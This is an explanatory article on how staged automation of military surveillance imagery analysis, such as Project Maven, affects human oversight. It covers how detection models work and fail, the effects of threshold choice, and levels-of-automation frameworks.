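# Human oversight in the staged automation of military surveillance analysis

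## Surveillance imagery and the people who examine it

Military surveillance imagery consists of the photographs, video and radar images that armed forces take from aircraft and satellites to learn what is on the ground and what is happening there. Imagery analysts are trained to examine this material and report what it shows and what it means. Since 2017 the US armed forces, and later some of their allies, have given part of that work to machine-learning software, which learns to find objects from examples people have marked. As the software takes on more, the analyst's job changes from examining the imagery to checking what the software finds, and then to accepting or rejecting what it recommends. Whether the analyst still oversees anything at that point depends on what they can see, check and refuse.

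Most of the public evidence is American, and the US government keeps much of the record secret. In the spring of 2026, reporters asked the Pentagon and its eleven major commands about Maven, the main American system. Several commands referred them to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Many of the published numbers come from officials seeking budgets or companies selling software, and outsiders can seldom check them.

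### From sensor to report

The most familiar surveillance imagery is drone video, which the US military calls full-motion video. An aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper streams video of a small patch of ground for hours. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the picture to Google Earth and wrote that a single drone produces many terabytes a day.

Wide-area video covers more ground in less detail. An array of cameras on one aircraft records a whole town at perhaps two frames a second, with each car only a few pixels long. The video is useful largely because it can be replayed. After a bomb goes off, an analyst can run the recording backwards and follow the vehicle that left the bomb to the house it came from. Allen describes analysts in Iraq replaying drone video in the same way after roadside bombs.

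Satellite photographs show a large area in fine detail at one instant, but cloud and darkness block the view, and the satellite may not pass again for hours. Radar satellites fill some of that gap. A synthetic-aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes it gathers as it moves, so it works at night and through cloud. The picture looks little like a photograph (metal edges appear bright and smooth tarmac appears black), and reading it takes separate training. Commercial firms now sell both kinds of image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and government, keeps an unclassified store of such images. The store held 1.4 million images in nearly 200 terabytes, or about 140 megabytes an image, according to NGA (2025).

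Suppose a satellite photographs a military vehicle depot. The data then goes through three steps, which the armed forces abbreviate to PED: processing, exploitation and dissemination. In processing, a ground station receives the raw signal, and software turns it into a picture, corrects the distortion caused by the viewing angle and terrain, matches each pixel to a point on the map, and files the picture by time and place. In exploitation, an analyst compares the picture with last week's, counts forty trucks where there were twelve, and judges from their shape and spacing what kind they are and what their arrival might mean. In dissemination, the analyst writes a report, marks the trucks on a copy of the image, sets the secrecy level and sends the report to whoever requested it. Sharing the report with an ally also requires a foreign disclosure decision. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What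 Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes that decision as notoriously slow.

The commander usually reads the analyst's report without studying the image, so if the analyst has mistaken fuel trucks for missile carriers, nobody later in the process is well placed to notice.

### The analyst's shift

Much of an ordinary shift is dull. Allen found people counting cars, individuals or activities on screens, then typing the counts into PowerPoint slides or Excel spreadsheets. An analyst on a live feed may watch one compound for hours and type what appears into a chat window that the drone's crew reads. Analysts of still images work through a list of airfields, ports and depots, comparing each with how it looked last time.

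Analysts spend much of their time finding material to examine. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven from its start, told an interviewer in 2026 that people had spent 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. The figure comes from an advocate and is suspiciously neat, but CSIS also describes analysts moving between disconnected systems and even consulting printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has complained that people who stare at a screen for sixteen hours "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things".

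Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp, NGA's director, said in May 2026 that AI would handle volume, speed and pattern recognition, while people would still do the critical thinking and ask "What does this actually mean?" (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). These tasks may be harder to separate than that suggests. Counting the trucks at one depot every week for a year teaches an analyst what is normal there, which makes that analyst the person most likely to notice an odd count.

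### Why the volume outgrew the workforce

In 2017, by Allen's account, a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone collected. The Defense Department had thousands of people doing this work and was hiring analysts as fast as it could, but most of the data still disappeared without anyone looking at it.

Satellites raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from Maxar's satellites. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), not counting those needed for the government's own satellites and drones. This overstates the shortage, because much of each day's imagery shows sea, cloud or empty ground that needs no expert, though a person or program still has to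 check the imagery to identify those parts.

Bredenkamp (2026) told a House subcommittee in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, or grow by roughly 20 per cent a year. Her predecessor, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said that software had helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. An increase of that size every year would outpace the growth in data, but the figure covers only one year and starts from a point at which most of the imagery went unseen. "Sorted through" could also include images that software scanned and no analyst opened.

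Detection software also creates a backlog. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reported Whitworth's statement in May 2025 that millions of detections reach NGA each day. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 350 eight-hour shifts to review a million. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection*, NGA sought better tools in mid-2026 for spotting changes that should go on its maps because commercial products still typically needed analysts to mark out each area by hand before any comparison could start.

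### How machine learning entered

Programs that recognise military objects in imagery are decades older than Maven. In the 1980s and 1990s, automatic target recognition programs typically compared a patch of a radar or infrared image with stored templates of known vehicles. In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the Air Force assembled MSTAR, a standard test collection of radar images of tanks and other vehicles at known angles. Programs scored very well on it when the test images resembled the templates. They did much worse when a crew had turned the turret, bolted on extra equipment or half hidden the vehicle, as crews often do in war. Deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from labelled examples which features matter, handled far more variety, but people had to supply the examples.

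Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get such networks into a combat theatre within six months of funding. Advisers from industry and universities had told the department to begin with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. The department chose drone video. The team, which began with six people, had workers label more than 150,000 images by hand. In early December 2017 it gave its first algorithms to analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State. Allen put the cost at about $70 million and reported strong praise from users.

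The reporter Katrina Manson later described a more ambitious purpose for the project. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her 2026 book, she writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. She also writes that he pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought using them was the only way to improve them. Manson interviewed Cukor every week for a year, so her evidence of his intentions is better than anything public in 2017. The two accounts are compatible if counting cars was the first step and targeting was the goal.

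Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over as the main contractor. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took the imagery side, including the labelled data and the algorithms (Defense One, *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program*, 2022), while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Palantir's platform and managed its text functions.

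"Maven" now covers two different things. NGA Maven uses models to find and label objects in satellite pictures and drone video. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported that it became a program of record in November 2023, which gives it a standing place in the defence budget. Maven Smart System is Palantir's command platform, which puts those detections on a shared map with intelligence reports, troop positions and supplies. US forces used it to choose and strike targets in the 2026 war with Iran. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that the platform also become a program of record by the end of September and that its oversight move from NGA to CDAO. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as written, the order should change nothing for NGA Maven, and that she meant to check.

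The two systems also serve different people. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. She described Maven Smart System as a platform that operators use and intelligence feeds. CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. Both accounts can be true, but when a platform shows detections directly to operators, analysts review them first only if someone insists on it.

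Published user counts mix up NGA Maven and Maven Smart System. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, but CSIS attaches the same number and month to Maven Smart System. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that "people using Maven" had gone from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Palantir claims that the platform's user base doubles every six months. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate gives about 50,000 the following January and 127,000 by September, so the three figures probably count users of the same system, which is probably Maven Smart System.

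None of these figures is a count of imagery analysts. The Marine Corps opened Maven to its whole force, including reserves, in October 2026, and about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Marines also file routine situation reports through it, so a user may well be a supply officer who has never had to read a radar image.

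The most recent precise figure for data feeds is from 2024, when there were 179 sources at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Manson reports that the system as a whole has more than 150 feeds and includes the work of over fifty companies, and that NATO began using a version in the spring of 2025. Defense officials told Terrill's newspaper, *Military Times*, that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day as well as imagery.

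### Three stages

People and software can divide the work on the depot photograph in three ways. At the analysis stage, a person examines the photograph and judges that forty trucks are there, perhaps with software suggesting boxes around some of them. At the supervision stage, software examines it first, along with thousands of other images that nobody has opened, and reports forty trucks. A person checks that output and handles exceptions, such as a vehicle the software could not name. At the approval stage, software combines the count with radar images, intercepted messages and older reports to recommend an action, such as sending a drone to watch the depot tonight, and a person accepts or rejects it. If ten of the trucks are wooden decoys, the analyst has a fair chance of noticing that their shadows are wrong. The supervisor has that chance only if he or she opens this image, and the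 approver may see only the number forty.

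## How software finds objects in imagery, and how it fails

At the supervision and approval stages, people mostly look at what a detection model has picked out for them. A detection model is a neural network that marks the objects it has learned to find in an image. If it fails to mark a missile launcher, the analyst may never open that image, so the model's mistakes limit what later human checks can catch.

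### From labelled images to scored boxes

A detection model learns from images that people have labelled. A labeller opens an image, draws a rectangle around each truck and types "truck". Whitworth said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* that some of NGA's people have been identifying objects for thirty or forty years, and the agency uses labelling to pass their skill to a model.

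Labelling images is slow and expensive. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions a labelling effort worth more than $700 million, probably spread over several years. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, cite about 26 seconds to draw a box and about one second to accept or reject a box drawn by software. They used the quicker method on their own images, but a person who only accepts or rejects boxes never adds one for a vehicle the software missed.

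The training examples must also include things that are not trucks. Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that "negative examples often matter as much as positive detections." A model trained on hundreds of missile launchers and no crane lorries has no examples to teach it the difference, and it will probably mark the lorries as launchers.

Training then runs as a loop:

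1. A program cuts the images into tiles small enough for the network, often 640 pixels on a side.
2. The network turns each tile into a set of proposed boxes, with a score for each possible label.
3. The program compares these boxes with the ones people drew and computes a single number, the loss. The loss is large when a box is out of place, a label is wrong or an object has no box.
4. The program adjusts the network's millions of internal weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of tiles.

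Developers may repeat this for a hundred passes through the whole training set. They hold back some labelled images to choose the best version of the network, and others to test that version at the end. If any of the test images were also in the training set, the result partly reflects memorization.

For each object it finds, the trained model outputs the coordinates of a box, a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.83". On the Maven Smart System screen that CSIS describes, the user sees a yellow box. The score reflects how closely the pixels match patterns from training. It can be read as the chance that a truck is there only if someone has checked that about 83 of every 100 truck detections scoring 0.83 are correct, and that check holds only for similar images.

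Military objects are also very small in the frame. Whitworth contrasted his agency's problem with that of an airport camera checking a traveller's face. The traveller stands still and wants the camera to work, and the face fills about 80 per cent of the picture. The objects NGA looks for fill roughly 0.00002 per cent, a figure he said he had deliberately made imprecise. In a billion-pixel image, that is about 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels on a side.

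### Finding a tank and naming it

Detection establishes that an object is there. Classification gives its broad type, such as tank or truck, and identification gives the exact model, such as T-72. Research papers often use "classification" for both. A model that is good at detection may be poor at identification.

Two further tasks need more than one image. Tracking joins the detections of one vehicle in successive video frames into a path. It fails when the vehicle disappears behind a building, or when two similar cars pass close together and the software swaps them. Change detection compares two images of the same place and marks what differs. It can flag a kind of object that nobody has labeled, which a detection model usually cannot do. But snowfall or a lower sun alters almost every pixel, so the software has to separate those changes from the arrival of twenty-eight trucks.

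Pierson notes that much intelligence work requires knowing only that an object is a tank. Targeting often requires knowing the tank's model, because whether it is a T-72 or a T-90 can have operational and legal consequences and affect the risk of escalation. Many armies operate the T-72, but far fewer have the T-90.

The T-90 is hard to distinguish from the T-72 partly because Russian engineers developed it from the T-72, and the two share much of their hull. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, that hull is about 23 pixels long and 12 wide, which gives the software some 270 pixels for telling a tank from a field. The turret fittings that differ between the two models are often less than a metre across, so the software may have only two or three pixels for telling them apart.

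Two T-72s may also look less alike than a T-72 and a T-90, because of the same turned turrets and added equipment that threw off older template-matching programs. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes this as the general difficulty in telling apart bird species or car models, where differences are small between classes and large within them. The problem is worse in radar images. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) reports tests of software on eight T-72 variants from the MSTAR collection and describes the variants as "almost indistinguishable".

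Labels are also scarce. Almost any picture of a vehicle helps to train a vehicle detector, but training a network to recognise a T-90 takes pictures of T-90s, labelled by someone who can identify one. These labels go out of date when the enemy modifies its tanks.

### What a threshold hides

Since every detection has a score, someone has to decide how high the score must be before a person sees the detection. That cut-off is the threshold. Three ratios describe what happens at any given threshold:

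Recall = real objects flagged ÷ all real objects

Precision = real objects flagged ÷ everything flagged

False-alarm rate = empty tiles flagged ÷ all empty tiles

Suppose software searches 100,000 image tiles for missile launchers, and 100 tiles contain one launcher each while the other 99,900 are empty. At a loose threshold, the software has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, so it flags 90 launchers and 999 empty tiles. At a strict threshold, recall falls to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent.

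| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Empty tiles flagged | 999 | about 100 |
| Total tiles flagged | 1,089 | about 170 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |

At the loose threshold, eleven of every twelve flagged tiles are empty despite a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent, because launchers are rare. If the same software searched an area where 10,000 of the 100,000 tiles held a launcher, it would flag 9,000 launchers and 900 empty tiles, and precision would be 91 per cent. A company can therefore honestly report high precision on a test set full of launchers and deliver software that mostly raises false alarms over open country.

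"Accuracy", the figure that officials and newspapers quote most often, can mislead even more. At the loose threshold the software classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 tiles correctly, so it is 99 per cent accurate. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99,900 correctly and be 99.9 per cent accurate.

The choice of threshold determines how much time analysts spend checking tiles. At ten seconds a tile, an analyst needs about three hours to check 1,089 tiles and under half an hour to check 170. The loose threshold adds 919 tiles to the queue, and 20 of them contain launchers, so each extra launcher adds about 46 tiles, or just under eight minutes of checking. Most commanders would probably accept that for a missile launcher. They might not if the analyst had ten other regions to cover that night, or if the object were a supply truck.

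Whoever sets the threshold decides which launchers the analyst sees. If an engineer sets it when installing the software, the analyst may not know that anyone made that decision. The software probably seems better with the strict setting, because the analyst's screen is tidier, more of the flags are right, and the thirty missed launchers never appear.

Analysts can measure precision during ordinary work by counting how many flags turn out to be real, but to measure recall they would also have to search the tiles that the software did not flag. In the example, the 98,911 unflagged tiles at the loose threshold contain 10 launchers, so someone opening them at random would find one launcher in about every 9,900 tiles.

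Precision and recall can be far apart in practice. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five ready-made detectors on 3,592 aerial images containing 86,558 labelled objects. OWLv2 flagged 21,408 real objects and raised 47,058 false alarms, for a precision of 31 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent. Grounding DINO reached 93 per cent precision in one configuration by flagging only 2,174 objects in all, and it missed more than 84,000.

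Researchers compare models by average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold. They lower the threshold step by step, record precision at each level of recall, and average the results, so a perfect model scores 100 per cent. To decide whether a box is correct, they usually divide the area shared by the software's box and the person's box by the total area the two cover. AP50 counts a box as correct if this ratio is at least 50 per cent, and a stricter measure averages the results for minimums from 50 to 95 per cent.

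### New terrain, snow and concealment

A network learns whatever patterns separate the labelled objects from their surroundings in its training images, and some of those patterns come from where the images happened to be taken. If most of the training tanks were dark shapes on pale desert, the network learns darkness against a pale background as part of the pattern for "tank". It may then miss a whitewashed tank in a snowy field and flag a dark farm shed as a tank.

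Something like this happened in February 2022, when US forces in Europe began using Maven to help Ukraine. Manson said in an interview with Jon Bateman that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). The staff gathered more satellite images and asked Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. The companies retrained the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv as training material, and the software started to find objects. The episode shows that retraining can work quickly, but the conditions were unusually easy, with many tanks in the open on a known road.

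Panev and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, trained three kinds of vehicle detector on three large collections of aerial photographs. They then used an image generator to produce 5,453 artificial aerial scenes covering 304 combinations of conditions, such as scene type, season and weather. The detectors repeatedly performed poorly on cities and industrial areas, and they showed similar weaknesses on real photographs. Adding about 2,000 real images of a weak scene type to training sets of between 28,000 and 147,000 images raised AP50 by up to 13 per cent. Knowing where a model fails thus seems to greatly reduce the extra data needed to improve it, at least for civilian vehicles that nobody has tried to hide.

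Snow and rain also obscure the details that software needs to identify an object. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) gathered public photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-62, T-72 and T-90, and covered growing shares of each picture with grey marks. Some marks were broad bars, as if the vehicle stood behind trees, and others were scattered specks or streaks that imitated snow and rain. One model identified 81 per cent of the clear pictures correctly. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, it identified around 59 per cent correctly behind bars but only around 21 per cent in simulated rain. The bars left whole strips of the vehicle visible, while the specks and streaks obscured parts of it all over.

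The same group found that training for the task can help less than it seems to. They took a general model that identified 56 per cent of the clear pictures correctly and retrained its final layer on 16 photographs of each vehicle type, which raised that score to 88 per cent. Averaged over every level of simulated snow, from none to total, the score rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent, calculated from their figures. Tests on clear days alone would therefore have shown a large improvement that soldiers using the model in winter would hardly have noticed.

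Unlike the weather, an enemy adapts to the software. Hiding an object under netting, foliage or a roof lowers its score until it falls below the threshold and the software misses it. Decoys cause false detections, because a good wooden launcher looks enough like a real one to score highly. Raising the threshold removes crane lorries and odd shadows but leaves the decoys, so they can make up a larger share of the analyst's shorter queue.

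Concealment also affects which launchers the software misses. If recall is 90 per cent, the missed tenth are more likely to be the launchers whose crews took the most trouble to hide them than a random sample, and those may be the ones a commander most wants to find. If a unit puts all its launchers under the same netting, the software may miss all of them.

Models therefore need new labelled images whenever the terrain, the season, the sensor or the enemy's habits change. According to Pierson, secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval processes freeze a model in the version that passed. Approvers have reason to freeze it, since a model retrained overnight is in effect a new model with an unknown error rate. MeriTalk reported that by May 2025 NGA had accredited two models against formal criteria, with a standard information card for each, which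 is slow compared with overnight retraining.

Retraining a detector for one setting can also make it worse in another. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, retrained detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities and tested them on military footage. One detector's AP50 rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on video shot from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on video shot from the ground.

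### Published accuracy figures

Little public information exists on how well military models perform, and most of the published figures lack the details that would make them useful. The first figure dates from December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its combat trials. But a specialist who helped to test the early software told Manson that it was "really not very good at all", partly because nobody had built a store of labelled images of tanks and weapons like the one that internet users build when they click on traffic lights and cats (Metacast's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project*).

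In the best-known comparison with people, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly recognised a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven falling to as low as 30 per cent in snow. These figures are out of date, since the models have gone through several generations. They appear to measure recall, the share of tanks found, but press reports gave no false-alarm rate. Software that finds 60 per cent of tanks with few false alarms is a very different tool from software that finds 60 per cent but often mistakes barns for tanks.

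NGA's more recent statements contain no numbers. The agency credits Maven with improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That may well be true for common objects in clear images, but outsiders cannot tell what the claim covers because NGA does not specify the object, the conditions or the threshold.

Liezenga and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test on military vehicles, although they did not test Maven. Their group of European defence firms and research institutes filmed Soviet-designed tanks, artillery and other vehicles at a military site in France and in snow in Norway, and ran eight families of ready-made detectors on 3,316 frames. Nobody outside the project had the footage, so no model could have trained on it. The best detector reached an AP50 of 29.3 per cent on a task that required it only to find people and vehicles,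 with tanks and vans counted as one class. On small objects filmed from the air, no detector reached 10 per cent on the stricter measure. They concluded that training on military images "is still crucial".

Those scores probably understate how useful an analyst would find the detectors. In some frames the scoring penalised the software for drawing its box around a tank's hull and leaving out the gun barrel, although an analyst would have been content to know that a tank was there. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from snowy Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of snow from that of the viewing angle.

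Pierson is much more confident. She considers the technology for change detection and for following objects over time mature, and says it is held back by institutions that still treat it as optional. The disagreement is partly explained by the systems they discuss, since she has in mind systems trained on government images, while Liezenga's group tested detectors that had not been trained on such images. Both consider relevant labelled data important, and Pierson says the shortage is most serious for identification good enough for targeting. She gives no figures for her claim that models sometimes outperform people working alone, so readers cannot check how far it extends beyond the easier tasks.

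Automatic recognition on board drones, with no analyst in between, has been less successful. Manson told Bateman that it had not succeeded on the drones she investigated. Developers had adapted Maven models using a large collection of images of Chinese ships, and the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. She blamed much of the trouble on late deliveries, bureaucratic quarrels and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

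### Foundation models and overhead imagery

Most detectors look for a fixed list of objects. Since about 2023 researchers have also tried multimodal foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast collections of pictures and text that can answer questions about an image in ordinary language. They appeal to analysts, who can ask for "a launcher under trees" without anyone first labelling thousands of launchers.

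Vision-language models do well at describing a whole scene. The survey *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025) reports that several of them sorted aerial scenes into types such as airports, ports and farmland with over 91 per cent accuracy on one standard test, without any training for that test. The model in *Earth-OneVision* (2026) reached 97.3 per cent on another.

Locating one object within the scene is harder for them. On one test, the Earth-OneVision model correctly located 65 per cent of objects from a written description, against 84 per cent for a specialist model, which its developers blame on extremely small targets. It still beat earlier models on three of the five tests of this kind. In the launcher search, the difficult part is finding the small object, so a model that reliably labels the scene "forest with a road" saves the analyst little work.

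Detectors also miss more objects when given long lists of possible labels. When Tsourveloudis asked Grounding DINO to look for all 80 types of object at once, it found 218 of the 86,558 objects. When he told it which types each image contained and asked for them one at a time, it found 3,409, or 4 per cent, but an analyst searching new territory does not know in advance what is there. All five detectors he tested were trained mainly on photographs taken at ground level, where a car's wheels and doors are visible.

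Adapting such models to overhead images helps. In *DroneFINE* (2026), an unadapted model mistook rubbish skips for cars in drone pictures. The adapted version scored 2.3 percentage points higher in average precision than the previous best on a standard drone test. This useful gain comes from the same remedy as before, more images of the kind the software will analyse.

*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, put 19 models through 28 tasks on 9,275 images, some of them unpublished pictures from a Chinese commercial satellite. The models handled some whole-image questions well, but did poorly at precise location, at changes over time, and when blur, noise or a switch to radar degraded the image. Fu and colleagues also asked questions without supplying the picture, and found that many of the models built for satellite imagery relied more on the wording of the question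 than on the image. This is worrying for an analyst, because an answer based on what is usually true of a depot will be wrong when something unusual happens there.

Only a few public tests use military vehicles. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary detector to find each vehicle, then gave the cropped picture to a language model to identify. At its best, GPT-4o named about 73 per cent of military vehicles correctly at one and two kilometres, and 36 per cent at three to five. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 73 per cent is probably out of date. The drop with distance is more likely to persist, because a tank five kilometres away covers few pixels whichever model is used.

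In the same study, GPT-4o labelled a tank in simulated heavy rain as a boat. When prompted to reason step by step, it produced an explanation that cited the curved hull and surrounding water and concluded that the vehicle was "designed for water navigation". A supervisor who read this coherent explanation without looking at the image would have had little reason to doubt it.

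## What a degree of human oversight is

Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have tried to measure how tasks are divided between machines and people. Their schemes describe fairly well how an imagery analyst's job changes as software takes it over. But nearly all of them measure automation rather than oversight, and two analysts whose jobs have the same automation score may differ greatly in how many of the software's mistakes they can catch.

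### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The operators worked with murky video and delayed signals, so it helped to give a computer part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels to describe how much of the job the computer does. Sheridan later explained in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

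Suppose an officer has to decide whether to send a drone tonight to watch the depot with forty trucks. The table applies the ten levels to that decision. It paraphrases the 2000 version, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*.

| Level | What the computer does | The drone over the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer thinks of a drone, picks one and orders it |
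| 2 | Offers every option | Lists every aircraft and satellite that could watch the depot |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the three that could get there before dark |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests one Reaper |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the Reaper when the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Sends the Reaper in five minutes unless the officer cancels |
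| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends the Reaper and notifies the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends the Reaper, and the officer finds out by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sends the Reaper and may or may not notify the officer |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Sends the Reaper whatever the officer thinks |

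The steps between levels change different things. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how many options the officer has to weigh, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the officer is told afterwards. Moving from 8 to 9 therefore changes little for an officer who could not have stopped the drone from leaving at either level. Moving from 5 to 6, however, means that an officer who is away from the desk has in effect agreed to let the drone leave.

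Many later designers treated the list as a ladder to climb, although according to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it as guidance on design. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected" (quoted in Shneiderman, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

### Four functions, each with its own level

The ten levels leave out how anyone learned that forty trucks were at the depot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes this by dividing the work into four functions and giving each its own level. Human-factors papers usually call these functions "stages", but they are different from the three stages of analysis, supervision and approval.

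At the depot, acquiring information means collecting pictures and choosing which ones to look at. Analysing it means finding the trucks, counting them and judging why they are there. Selecting a decision means deciding whether to send the drone, and carrying it out means getting the order to the crew. The next table shows who does what at each stage.

| Function | Analysis stage | Supervision stage | Approval stage |
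|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The analyst chooses which images to open; software may sort the list | Software scans every image and chooses what to show; the analyst may open others | Software gathers images, radar, intercepts and old reports |
| Analysing it | The analyst finds, counts and interprets; software may suggest boxes | Software finds and labels; the analyst checks, corrects and handles exceptions | Software combines everything into an assessment; the approver reads the result |
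| Selecting a decision | An officer decides, using the analyst's report | An officer decides, using the checked detections | Software recommends; the approver accepts or rejects |
| Carrying it out | People send the order | People send the order, perhaps on a form that software filled in | Software or a person sends the order once the approver accepts |

In the move from analysis to supervision, the software takes over choosing which images matter and examining them, and at approval it also takes over proposing what to do. The ten-level list alone would put both analysis and supervision at level 1, because in both the officer gets no help with the decision about the drone. Yet at supervision the software has examined thousands of images that nobody opened, which is probably the largest change in the analyst's work. Approval is level 4, or level 5 if the officer's click sends the order.

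The amount of work left to the person also varies within a single function. One unit may release a detection only after an analyst confirms it, while another may release every detection that scores above 0.95 unless an analyst removes it within ten minutes. Both are at the supervision stage, with software examining the imagery, but if the analyst in the second unit falls behind, the unit releases detections unreviewed, including any errors.

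*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides the work differently, treating generating options and selecting one as separate tasks. The distinction matters at the approval stage because an officer may choose freely among three options and still depend on the software that produced them. If the software never listed "look again with a radar satellite", a busy officer may well not think of it.

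Human-factors researchers combine functions and levels into a single measure, the degree of automation, to compare whole systems. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if software does more within a function or covers more of the later functions. Researchers want this measure because experiments have tended to link a higher degree with better routine performance and worse recovery when the software fails.

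Degrees of automation can only rank systems, and they cannot rank every pair. Suppose one system labels every vehicle unaided but leaves the decision about the drone entirely to the officer, while another only suggests boxes to an analyst but recommends a drone mission. Deciding which is more automated requires weighing unaided labelling against a recommendation, and there is no agreed way to do that. The three stages avoid this problem because the software at approval does everything it does at supervision and also recommends something.

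### A scale for mapping after hurricanes

The best-known attempt to write a scale specifically for overhead imagery came out of disaster relief. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, more than 5,300 volunteers drew over 950,000 building outlines in about five weeks, so that responders could estimate where people lived. Lindenbaum, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *The Rise of Augmented Analysis*, asked how much of that tracing software could do. They borrowed the form of the car industry's six levels of driving automation:

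- Level 0: people do the mapping with ordinary mapping software.
- Level 1: machine learning gives a rough count of a broad type of object, for uses where large errors are tolerable.
- Level 2: it suggests one thing to a person, either an outline or a label such as "hospital".
- Level 3: it produces both the outline and the specific label, and a person assesses them.
- Level 4: it does the complete labelling automatically within a limited area, though the result still goes to a person.
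- Level 5: it does so for the whole globe.

This scale measures how much of the labelling is done by software and over how much ground. Of the three stages, levels 0 to 2 belong to analysis and level 3 to supervision. No level corresponds to approval, because deciding which town gets the generators is a separate job from labelling.

Geography is the useful addition, because a detector that deserves level 4 in the desert where its developers trained it may deserve only level 2 in snow, and neither the ten levels nor the four functions record that difference. The scale transfers less well to military surveillance, because an enemy may disguise or move its equipment. In Puerto Rico the hospitals were not disguised, and a building that a volunteer missed normally stayed where it was and could be found later.

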